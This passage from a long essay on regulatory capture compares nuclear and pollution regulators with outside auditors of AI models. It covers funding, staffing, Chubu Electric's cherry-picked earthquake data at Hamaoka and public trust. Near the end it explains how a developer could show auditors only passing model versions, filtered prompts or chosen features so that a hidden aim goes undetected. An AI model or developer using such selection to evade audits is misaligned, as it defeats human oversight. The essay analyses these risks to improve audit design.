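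Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It did use those penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. More honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

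Random assignment reduced the auditor's risk of losing a client, repeat measurements raised the chance of exposure, and the accuracy bonus increased what an auditor would lose if exposed. The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat measurements, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, even an auditor with no client to please might skip the measurements.

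The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but not under the old system. Auditors also became more accurate at their old-system plants when a college had recently checked their work elsewhere, perhaps because they realised someone might check those plants too.

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that officials could not choose the auditor either. Plants now pay for their audits again, but the price is fixed and they no longer decide who gets the money. This puts the auditors in a position closer to the NRC's.

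Other governments may find this harder to copy. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a review by 3ie, which supports evaluations of development policy, attributes the reform partly to local conditions, including court supervision, active citizens, and wide agreement that the old audits had failed. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for assigning auditors at random, according to the legal website TaxTMI. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs to pool payments, rotate auditors, and strongly penalise false reports.

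### Who pays to examine AI models

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators of AI models generally get their funding from both philanthropy and developers' payments. Some governments pay for their own testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, had about £66 million a year in funding.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. Developers take part voluntarily, negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and can influence what it examines, when, and how much it publishes. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model. In the inequality, *V* is then the value of future access, which could exceed any fee for an organisation that exists to study these models.

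METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk showed that this pressure does not always work. But there are few leading developers, so an evaluator that loses one loses much of its work. A big accounting firm with hundreds of clients risks less by offending one.

Exposure is also less likely than in Gujarat, because a second evaluator cannot simply repeat a measurement of a model's goals. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that might suit AI better, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes what is being audited and checks whether the auditor reports the change. A funder could secretly include a model with a planted goal in an evaluator's ordinary work, though the evaluator might recognise the test.

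### Pools, levies and insurers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluators and pay them. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Five companies would together contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year, compared with the $819 million the NRC collects.

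The fund would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and the fixed percentage would stop the developer from bargaining over the amount. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can get into trouble under antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between companies and to have a protected way of reporting interference.

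The weakness is that the fund would be voluntary, at least at first. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. A company that disliked the findings could stop contributing, or could argue that less of its spending was on general-purpose AI. If one large contributor left, the fund would have less money for every evaluator, so its managers might become cautious on the evaluators' behalf. Random assignment would also help less with a handful of developers and evaluators than it did with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms.

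Developers could not withdraw from a compulsory levy, and Brundage and colleagues note that even a small one could pay for far more auditing than happens now. The levy would resemble the NRC's fees and share their main problem, because someone in government would have to set the rate and developers would lobby for a lower one. The legislature could write a formula into law instead of voting on the amount each year, which would make threats like the one in 1998 harder to carry out but would also make it harder to punish a wasteful or incompetent auditor.

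Insurers might have a stronger incentive to find the truth, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The idea is old. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, local businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection companies. But boilers fail one at a time, and insurers can learn from many small accidents. Koivula and Tlaie point out that a serious AI failure could cause losses around the world at once, and that insurance would work as an incentive only if the law made developers clearly liable for harm. Insurers also have little reason to pay for research into disasters that their policies don't cover, and some have already asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies.

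Brundage and colleagues also mention charging businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, such as hospitals or banks. These businesses want accurate reports, but each would prefer the others to pay. The paper endorses none of these arrangements, because hardly anyone has tested them, and calls for more research. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around for auditors.

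None of these payment schemes would by itself give an evaluator access to a developer's systems. NRC inspectors have a legal right to enter the plants whose owners pay the agency's fees, but an AI evaluator paid from a voluntary fund would still need the developer's permission.

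## Staffing: who knows enough to examine, and where they come from

The right to enter a reactor building is of little use to inspectors who can't tell a sound pump from a failing one. Most people who can tell learned by designing, building or running reactors, often for the companies the regulator oversees. Hiring them may bring the industry's assumptions and friendships into the regulator, but without them it has to take the companies' word on anything difficult.

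Japan's parliamentary inquiry thought NISA had too little expertise to resist the power companies. In the summary published by the National Diet of Japan, the inquiry recommended that a new regulator have staff who met global standards and more exchanges with regulators abroad.

### NISA's short-term managers

NISA relied on officials on loan from other parts of the government, who moved on after a few years. Its head changed about every two years. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, lists six heads between January 2001 and August 2011. The heads of Sweden's regulator averaged seven years in the job, and the head of Finland's could stay until age 67.

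Three people led NISA between the time it ordered TEPCO's earthquake reassessment and the tsunami. Kenkichi Hirose was head when the order was given, Yasuhisa Komoda succeeded him, and Nobuaki Terasaka became head a month after the final report was due. Each could have seen the unfinished work as someone else's responsibility, although that does not prove that any of them did.

Officials who move every two years have little time to grow close to a company, but they know less than the company's engineers, who stay. Their next job may also be in the ministry that promotes the industry. Kazuo Matsunaga, who led Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, for 15 months from June 2004, later became the most senior civil servant at METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

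The government tried to make up for NISA's lack of expertise by appointing university academics to advisory committees. NISA's own reviewers relied on guides that the Nuclear Safety Commission had written for its separate reviews. NISA depended largely on individual staff to follow developments abroad, so it could lose track of a foreign safety measure when the person who had read about it moved on. Morimoto and Sawada admit that some of their assertions may lack firm support, but the dates of the appointments are on record.

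### A support body with TEPCO's engineers in it

NISA turned to the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) for much of its technical work. Parliament passed the law creating JNES in 2002, after the discovery that TEPCO had falsified safety records, and the government assembled it from parts of three existing engineering and inspection bodies, according to the IAEA.

JNES opened in October 2003 with about 420 employees. The Japan Times' *12 Tepco staff to work for nuclear safety entity* (2003) reported that 12 were on loan from TEPCO and 25 from nine other power companies. Nearly one in eleven employees therefore came from a company JNES would help supervise. A TEPCO official said the government had asked for people who knew nuclear engineering. The government apparently needed TEPCO's engineers even after a scandal that had shut all 17 of the company's reactors for checks.

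After Fukushima, Japan moved these experts into the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), NISA's successor, which absorbed JNES in March 2014. The merger added 384 people and brought the NRA's staff to around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014).

The new agency still drew most of its staff from the old sources. In April 2022, 31% had come from METI or the science ministry, 26% from industry and 20% from JNES, and only 17% had joined as new graduates, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Recruitment, Training and Retaining of Personnel for the Regulatory Body* (2024). Forty-four per cent were 50 or older. The agency blames its recruiting difficulties on public aversion to nuclear work since 2011, fewer university courses, and the long hours and fairly low pay of government jobs.

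Some NRA staff are still on loan from industry. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a critical campaign group, objects in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that people from regulated companies and their subcontractors work in the licensing departments. The rules bar them from anything that concerns their own employer, and CNIC concedes that they are a small share of the 1,064 staff. Such rules prevent the most obvious favours, but an engineer on loan might still go easy on a practice that every company shares.

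### Descent from heaven

Officials also moved in the other direction, retiring to well-paid posts at companies their ministry oversaw, a practice the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". After the disaster, METI reviewed its own record and counted 68 former elite officials who had taken top positions at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, five of them at TEPCO, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011). Thirteen held such posts at the time of the count.

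Toru Ishida had run METI's energy agency, which included NISA. He left the ministry in the summer of 2010 and became a senior adviser to TEPCO the following January, two months before the tsunami. The Japan Times' *METI hit for amakudari habits that put retirees in Tepco* (2011) reports that the government responded by urging former senior METI officials, including those from NISA, not to take jobs at power companies.

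Japan had already tried to regulate the practice. Before a reform in 2008, officials needed permission to join a company with close ties to their ministry during their first two years out of office, according to *Ending "Amakudari" Descent from Heaven at Last?*. Japan Press Weekly, which has links to the Japanese Communist Party, says METI's senior retirees used to spend those two years as executives of banks and other firms before joining TEPCO's board. The reform limited officials' ability to ask companies to hire their colleagues, but Ishida still joined TEPCO within about six months of leaving office.

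The figures are better evidence of a motive than of an effect. Sixty-eight people in 50 years is about 1.4 a year, and most METI officials could not have counted on such a job. But a ministry that places its senior people with power companies has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, and NISA's staff depended on that ministry for their careers.

### How the NRC keeps its engineers at a distance

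The NRC hires its staff directly, and many of its engineers and inspectors come from the US Navy's reactor programme. This gives it a supply of people who have run reactors without working for a power company. Japan has no nuclear navy to supply such people. Morimoto and Sawada found in 2005 that the previous four directors of the NRC's reactor office had each served three to seven years and had more than 20 years' experience in nuclear safety.

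In 2016 the NRC's inspectors, who numbered about 1,000, had two years of training, while Japan's 150 had a two-week course, according to Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review*. At the time, the NRA planned to nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States to learn.

An inspector who lives beside a plant for decades may come to see its managers as neighbours, so the NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site. Federal law also permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Neither of these legal restrictions stops a former NRC engineer from joining a plant operator and advising it behind the scenes.

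NRC experts also have a formal way to challenge their own agency. Under its procedure for "differing professional opinions", an employee explains in writing what they disagree with and what could happen if the agency ignores it. A panel reviews the case, the employee can appeal to the commissioners or the top manager, and the agency publishes the outcome if the employee asks. Morimoto and Sawada think a similar process at NISA could have led to a prompt revision of its tsunami assumptions. But someone would have had to use it, and an official on a two-year loan might have been reluctant to.

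### When expertise protects, and when it misleads

Inexpert regulators can be strict as well as weak. After Fukushima, NRA examiners wanted power companies to chain down emergency fire engines and generator trucks so that an earthquake could not topple them. A TEPCO executive complained to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident that nobody had tested how such demands would work over a whole accident, when staff might lose time removing the chains. The executive had an interest in lighter rules, but the commission shared the concern. Charles Casto, a former NRC regional administrator, told the commission that Japan's inspectors were still auditing performance, while a mature regulator would also use judgement.

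Experience makes an expert better than an outsider at spotting a bad calculation, but it can also make the expert complacent and too quick to accept a familiar one. Expertise also has to reach the people who need it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's knowledge of corrosion did not reach the inspectors who saw the deposits on the reactor lid.

Economists have tested, mostly outside nuclear power, whether the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

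Studies of financial regulators, by contrast, tend to count against the idea that officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of lawyers at the US stock market regulator and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to advertise their skill, although some groups of cases better fitted the idea that lawyers eased off to win jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. That is hard to explain if banks reward leniency, and easier to explain if strict rules make people who understand them more valuable.

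The difference may come from what a future employer can see. A law firm can watch a government lawyer win a difficult case and may want to hire that lawyer. A patent applicant can easily notice an examiner's favour, which is hard for anyone else to detect. Nuclear inspection is probably more like patent examination, because the operator, unlike the public, knows which questions an inspector chose not to ask.

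### The NRC's recent losses

The NRC's advantage in staff has been shrinking. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the loss came from voluntary retirements, which presumably included some of the most experienced staff. NRC officials and most of the outsiders GAO interviewed also said that competition from industry had become a bigger problem.

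Politics contributed to the NRC's loss of staff. Camacho reported in February 2026 that the agency had lost more than a tenth of its staff in the year since Trump took office, about a third of them through government-wide buyouts. The NRC fired its top manager and promoted a longtime employee to the post. Its general counsel resigned, and an energy industry lawyer who had just worked briefly at the Energy Department took over.

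The ADVANCE Act of 2024 let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award larger bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the bonuses, paying a total of $335,000 to 18 people. NRC officials told GAO that they had been reorganising the agency and first needed to work out which skills it lacked. The planning tool for that work has been delayed several times, and the NRC now expects to finish it by the end of December 2026.

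Meanwhile the agency expects many more applications for new types of reactor, which it must review within 18 months while rewriting its own rules. With fewer experts and fixed deadlines, reviewers may have to rely more on the applicants' analyses. GAO did not report that this had happened, and it recommended better planning rather than a return to earlier staffing levels.

### Who can examine a model's internals

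No professional body licenses interpretability researchers, so there is no official count of the people who could lead an audit of a model's goals. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is growing audit organisations quickly without losing quality. They suggest that organisations that lack some kind of expertise subcontract or form consortia, and they want an accreditation scheme with several tiers of certificate.

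Developers have an advantage in training people to examine AI systems. Anyone can practise on a model whose weights are public, but only a developer's staff and the few outsiders it admits can study the internals of its newest models. Universities teach the methods, mostly on smaller models. A nuclear navy gives people experience with reactors outside the power companies, but no equivalent institution gives researchers experience with the most advanced AI systems outside the companies that develop them.

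Examiners outside the companies have therefore recruited from them. The UK's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Its American counterpart chose Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety in 2024. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had also worked at OpenAI. Their experience is much of what makes their opinion of a model valuable, and having left a developer can be a sign of independence from it as much as of loyalty to it.

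AI developers can offer far more than a government salary scale allows, and they often pay partly in shares. Suppose an auditor still owns $2 million of shares in a former employer. A report that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost the auditor $100,000, even if the auditor never planned to work there again. The NRC bars many of its staff from owning shares in companies it regulates. An AI auditing body could adopt the same rule, but shares in a private company can be difficult to sell without the company's consent, so the developer might control when its former employee became eligible to audit it.

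### What a cooling-off period would cost

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Japan applied a similar rule to the leaders of its new nuclear regulator, the NRA, in 2012. According to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*, nobody who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years could be considered for chair or commissioner. The rule covered only those five posts, and the NRA could hardly have applied it to all its staff when it needed so many people from industry.

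How many AI auditors a waiting period would make unavailable depends on how often people move between developers and auditors. Suppose that in a field of 100 qualified people, ten move from developers to auditors each year and ten move back. If each had to wait a year before starting the new job, 20 would be unavailable at any time. A large profession with the same turnover would lose the same share of its people, but it could more easily find a substitute for any one of them. A year away would also leave an auditor's knowledge out of date, because developers replace their models every few months.

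A narrower rule, barring new auditors only from examining their former employer, would exclude fewer people. Somebody who had just left one of four leading developers could audit the other three immediately. The NRA similarly keeps borrowed engineers away from their own employers' cases. This works less well for auditors who want to join a developer, because an experienced auditor may have examined every leading developer's models and would have to wait before joining any of them. Some good researchers would refuse to become auditors on those terms.

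The wait could be longest for the few people who sign an audit's conclusions and shorter for those who run the tests. Somebody would have to pay them while they wait, because otherwise the people best able to afford a year without a salary would be those who had already made money from a developer's shares.

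## Evidence: how an independent regulator was misled at Hamaoka

An examiner with legal protection, secure funding and expert staff can still reach a false conclusion if the company it examines chooses the evidence. This happened to Japan's NRA, the agency that replaced NISA.

### What Japan changed after NISA

The NRA has a chair and four other commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints for five-year terms with parliament's consent. It is administratively under the Environment Ministry but makes its own decisions, and METI has no authority over it. Unlike NISA's officials, the NRA's staff may not, in principle, move to the offices that promote nuclear power, although the founding law allowed some exceptions in the first five years. The national budget funds the agency.

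The new regulator was often tough on the companies. Operators had to meet stricter rules before restarting a reactor, and only 15 reactors had restarted by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In 2020 the NRA revealed that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten drilling data about a fault beneath its Tsuruga plant. The company said it had only updated the data to reflect a new way of observing the fault. The NRA's chair called the explanation "preposterous", and the agency halted its review in 2021, according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering*. Five years before it heard about Hamaoka, the NRA therefore knew that an operator might alter its raw data.

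### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake

The Hamaoka plant is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the reactors down in 2011 at the government's request. It then built a 22-metre seawall and applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015.

To restart the Hamaoka reactors, Chubu needed the NRA to accept a figure for the strongest shaking the plant should be able to withstand. A lower figure can make earthquake-proofing cheaper and quicker, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) points out.

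Chubu used a computer program to simulate several possible future earthquakes. The program divided a fault into patches and added up the waves from a small earthquake in each. It used random numbers for details that seismologists cannot predict, such as exactly where in a patch the waves start, so every run produced a different wave. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it ran the program 20 times, averaged the results, and used the single wave closest to the average as the "representative wave".

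According to Chubu Electric's interim report to the NRA (March 2026), from about 2012 the company's staff produced many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 sets, and then chose the set whose representative wave they preferred. Each set followed the rule that Chubu had described, but the NRA did not know about the other sets.

In May 2018 the NRA made the review stricter by telling Chubu to consider an earthquake on a fault close to the plant, and to assume that earthquakes in the area could start nearer the surface than the 8 kilometres the company had proposed. Chubu settled on 5 kilometres. Staff went further that year than they had before. When none of the sets gave a suitable result, they put all the waves into a spreadsheet, kept those that stayed within a limit the company was already using for design, and picked one. They then searched the rest for 19 others that would make their chosen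 wave the closest to the average.

For some combinations of earthquakes, they checked the chosen wave with the colleagues who designed the plant's equipment before adopting it. The equipment design therefore partly influenced the choice of wave, even though the design was supposed to be based on that wave.

The NRA later found that Chubu had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

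Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for the anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the strongest horizontal shaking calculated for the nearby fault was 1,115 gal. The design limit was 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. Kamisawa guesses that staff were trying not to exceed the limit by much, which fits Chubu's own account of the spreadsheet. But in March 2026 Chubu had still not worked out what the result would be without the fabrication, so the real figure might be slightly or far higher.

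On 29 September 2023 the NRA judged Chubu's figure "broadly appropriate". According to minutes published by Shizuoka Prefecture, where the plant is, the prefecture's expert panels met the following January to discuss the figure because the NRA had accepted it. The minutes also show that the panels saw informing residents as part of their job.

### The arithmetic of selection

An invented example shows how much a company can gain by choosing among genuine calculations. Suppose each wave has a single strength, and the strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds lie between 90 and 110. On average, the lowest of 20 waves will be about 81, the lowest of 1,000 about 68, and the lowest of 30,000 about 59. The company finds a weaker wave because it has more waves to choose from, even though the earthquake is the same and every wave is a genuine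 output of the program.

Chubu could not submit the weakest wave, because it had promised one close to the average of 20. In the example, an honest representative wave has a strength of about 100. Suppose the company runs 1,000 waves, divides them at random into 50 sets, and submits the set with the lowest representative. This lowers the figure only to about 95, because strong and weak waves within each set largely cancel out. If the company instead puts the 20 weakest waves into one set, their average is about 76, and the wave nearest to that average looks typical. That may be why Chubu's staff began assembling sets by hand when the NRA's demands increased. Real waves vary in strength at many frequencies and in three directions, so these numbers do not estimate the error at Hamaoka.

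A reviewer who saw only the final 20 waves could recalculate the average, confirm that Chubu had picked the closest wave, and find nothing wrong. If the reviewer instead ran 20 new waves, their average would nearly always fall between 95 and 105, so 76 would look suspicious. The milder cheat, at 95, would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

### Two informants, 25 years apart

The NRA learned of the fraud from an informant, not from its review of the application. The informant reported it in February 2025 through a channel that the reactor regulation law provides. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the NRA normally publishes almost all its dealings with power companies, but kept this case secret to protect the informant and investigate carefully.

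The industry ministry had treated an earlier informant differently. In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for the American manufacturer General Electric, wrote to the ministry about false inspection records at Fukushima Daiichi. The ministry gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO. NISA took over the case when it opened in 2001, and the public heard nothing until August 2002, when NISA announced 29 suspected cases of falsification from the 1980s and 1990s. TEPCO's leaders resigned, but power company employees had learned that the ministry might identify them to their employer if they reported problems.

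One drawback of secrecy was that residents near Hamaoka did not know for almost a year that the NRA doubted a figure it had accepted. The reactors were shut down, so the delay put nobody in much danger. If they had been running, the NRA would have had a harder choice between protecting its source and warning residents.

### From denial to confession

The NRA first questioned Chubu in May 2025. After that meeting, Chubu's staff assured its president that they could answer the questions on technical grounds. Chubu made no admission at two more meetings, in July and September.

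At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the contracts and the contractor's reports, and insisted on the originals. Within a month, the department responsible had told Chubu's compliance office that one of the reports showed staff choosing among sets, and that it had no reasonable explanation. Chubu confessed to the NRA on 18 December. This one request for documents written by another company had produced more information than five months of interviews had.

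Chubu continued to tamper with the evidence during the inquiry. The NRA's secretariat reported in July 2026 that the company had rewritten data after the questioning began, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. "We suspect there was a cover-up," said the NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka.

Chubu also commissioned outside lawyers to investigate, and published their report in September 2026. The lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). They could not judge the other 17 because records were missing.

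People inside the company had objected for years. Chubu's interim report dates the first recorded complaint to August 2018, when someone in the department pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not explain how staff selected the waves. Others later urged the department to write down what it was really doing. World Nuclear News reports that whistleblowers raised the matter again in 2019 and 2021, and that senior managers dismissed their concerns.

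The lawyers did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chair, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the application team for delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Hayashi and Katsuno resigned, and Chubu withdrew its applications.

Parts of the report favoured the engineers. According to J-CAST News, it rejected the labels "fraud" and "falsification" and criticised the safety review itself. The Nagoya broadcaster CBC reported its finding that staff had their own theory to justify what they did. They may have reasoned that no simulated wave is the true one and that the review had already gone on for years. But if they thought their method was defensible, they could have described it to the NRA, as their colleagues kept asking them to.

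In November Chubu announced penalties for seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). At the start of December, Xinhua relayed Japanese reports that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the worst of four categories, but the NRA had not yet imposed its own penalty.

### Was the NRA captured?

The NRA's failure looks different from NISA's. NISA knew that TEPCO's work was overdue and let it wait, while the NRA pressed Chubu for harsher assumptions and got them. The NRA was strict about the assumptions it could see, such as the depth of an earthquake, but trusted calculations it could not see. Kamisawa argues that it should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu had produced it. That criticism is fair, especially after Tsuruga, but it concerns the agency's methods rather than its independence. Fixed terms and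 a ban on returning to METI could not have helped a reviewer discover that 49 other sets, or 99, existed.

### What would have exposed the selection

The regulator could run its own calculations, as Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked the NRA to do in November 2026. According to Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, Tatsumi quoted a statement in the lawyers' report that some of the misconduct would never have happened if the NRA had made such checks, and argued that Chubu had feared these checks most. Yamanaka refused, but said the NRA was considering requiring operators to keep important data traceable.

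Traceability would help, but an inspector could trace a submitted wave back to the run that produced it and still not learn about the runs that Chubu rejected. The contractor's reports did not include the rejected waves either. A stronger rule would require the operator to disclose every run and the contractor to send its records directly to the regulator, so that the operator could not edit them first.

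The NRA may also need better rules for its own records, since parliament depends on it for evidence much as the NRA depends on operators. In December Shimbun Akahata reported that the NRA's secretariat had apologised for using AI to alter documents about the Hamaoka case that it supplied to a member of parliament.

Fixing the analysis in advance would leave less to disclose. A program that starts from the same random number, called a seed, produces the same waves every time. If Chubu had first committed to a model of the fault and the NRA had then supplied the seeds, staff would have had only one set of 20 waves to submit. The company should not pick the seeds itself, because it could try thousands in private and register the best. This would not settle arguments about the fault, and the two sides would have to set a new plan each time the NRA demanded a new assumption, as it did in 2018.

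Surprise checks take much less work than repeating every assessment. At Hamaoka at least 92% of the assessments were improper, so a thorough check of one chosen at random would very probably have found a problem. Even if only one assessment in ten had been improper, 22 random checks would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one improper assessment. Operators must not know in advance which cases the regulator will pick. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated auditors' measurements also made their visits unannounced.

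Informants can reveal what none of these checks covers, including a private trial run that nobody recorded. But a regulator can't plan its inspections around them, because they come forward when they choose to, which at Hamaoka was some 13 years after the manipulation began. It can still keep their names confidential, act on what they report, and make sure that employees whose managers ignore them know where else to take their concerns.

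### The same choice in an AI audit

A developer that lets auditors examine a model has the same opportunities as Chubu to select the evidence. It saves many versions of the model during training, and could show the auditor the one that looks best. It could try thousands of prompts, discard any that produced something alarming, and have the auditor study the model's activations only on prompts that remained. It could also choose which internal features (patterns of activations that researchers have linked to particular ideas) to present. Every number the auditor saw might still be genuine. The developer could also pick comparison models that made a worrying result look normal, as Chubu did with its 19 companion waves.

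Suppose an audit detects nine in ten hidden aims, and a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with the same hidden aim. If the developer privately runs the auditor's tests on each version, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real chance would probably be lower, because versions of one model resemble each other. But an auditor who received only the version that passed would report no sign of a hidden aim, and would have no way of knowing about the other 19.

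## Credibility: when the public believes an examiner

After the NRA accepted Chubu's earthquake figure in 2023, people in Shizuoka had more reason to believe it than if they had only the company's word. But the figure rested on fraud, and until an informant came forward, the NRA was more credible on this point than it deserved to be.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is worth having only when it is well placed. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and lost their money, while some parents distrusted a sound measles vaccine and put their children at risk. O'Neill concluded that an audit that encourages trust in an untrustworthy company is not worth having, however popular.

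According to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, the 2011 disaster shook people's faith in the "safety myth" that nuclear plants were safe. Anyone who believed this because the regulator, NISA, had assured them of it was trusting an agency that was letting the plant's operator, TEPCO, put off its safety work.

People living near Three Mile Island may have made the opposite mistake. *Risk cognition and the public* reports surveys of residents within 50 miles of the plant in 1979, 1980 and 1982. Their trust in government and the utilities kept falling over those years, even though the NRC's reforms were probably making it a better regulator. The published summary does not single out the NRC, and residents may simply have thought the reforms came too late. Most residents still wanted nuclear plants to keep running, with better safeguards.

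### How people lose trust, and how they gain it

The usual explanation for such a slow recovery is that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). The data came from a survey documented in Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Participants read 45 news items about the managers of a fictitious nuclear plant. They rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers if it were the only thing they had heard.

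Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed all the answers, which were on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records were among the most damaging items, and a local board with the authority to close the plant was the most reassuring. A year without problems did little to raise trust in the managers, which is discouraging for any examiner whose best work is preventing accidents.

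Slovic thought bad news had more effect than good news partly because it is easier to see. A lie or an accident is a definite event, but nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation contains.

Later researchers suspected that the participants had already disliked nuclear power. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys in which people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. People with little trust in the nuclear industry also considered bad news more informative than good news. Eiser and White describe an experiment that attributed the same kinds of event to either a nuclear company or a drug company. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for the nuclear company, while the reverse was true for the drug company, which participants viewed more favourably.

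In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, but people in the middle still gave more weight to bad news than to good. A new examiner of AI models would presumably face many people in the middle, so Slovic's warning may apply to it better than to an old agency with established supporters and opponents.

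Eiser and White asked people how they would react to eight events at a nuclear plant, in which managers made correct or mistaken judgements and either disclosed them or kept them quiet. Trust fell by far the most when managers missed a real danger and then hid it. It fell much less when they admitted a similar mistake. Trust rose when managers shut the plant down, warned the neighbours and then explained that a faulty alarm was to blame. It rose slightly more in that case than when they openly reported a real danger.

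If that is right, the NRC's staff worried too much in 2001 about closing Davis-Besse without proof of a leak. The public would probably have forgiven a shutdown that revealed no problem if the agency had explained its reasons, although FirstEnergy and some senators might not have. Eiser and White call these results preliminary. They tested single events, and people would presumably lose patience with an agency that raised repeated false alarms.

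All these studies asked people to imagine how they would react, and the nuclear ones were about plant managers or the industry rather than regulators. In a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) warns that most studies are surveys, which give limited information about causes, and that the importance of trust varies by hazard and respondent.

### What surveys say about the regulators

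Surveys of trust in the NRC have had conflicting results. In testimony to a House committee, Kasperson (2011) cited polls in which majorities did not trust the NRC or the Energy Department, the two main agencies responsible for nuclear waste. But Bisconti Research's *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?* describes surveys from 2005 to 2015 in which people living near nuclear plants highly trusted the NRC as a source of information.

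Both could be accurate. The government had been arguing for decades about where to put nuclear waste, and Kasperson blamed much of the distrust on perceived missteps in handling it. The neighbours were asked who provides accurate information, and many of them knew people who worked at the plant. These surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so they cannot show whether trust in the NRC has risen or fallen since 1979.

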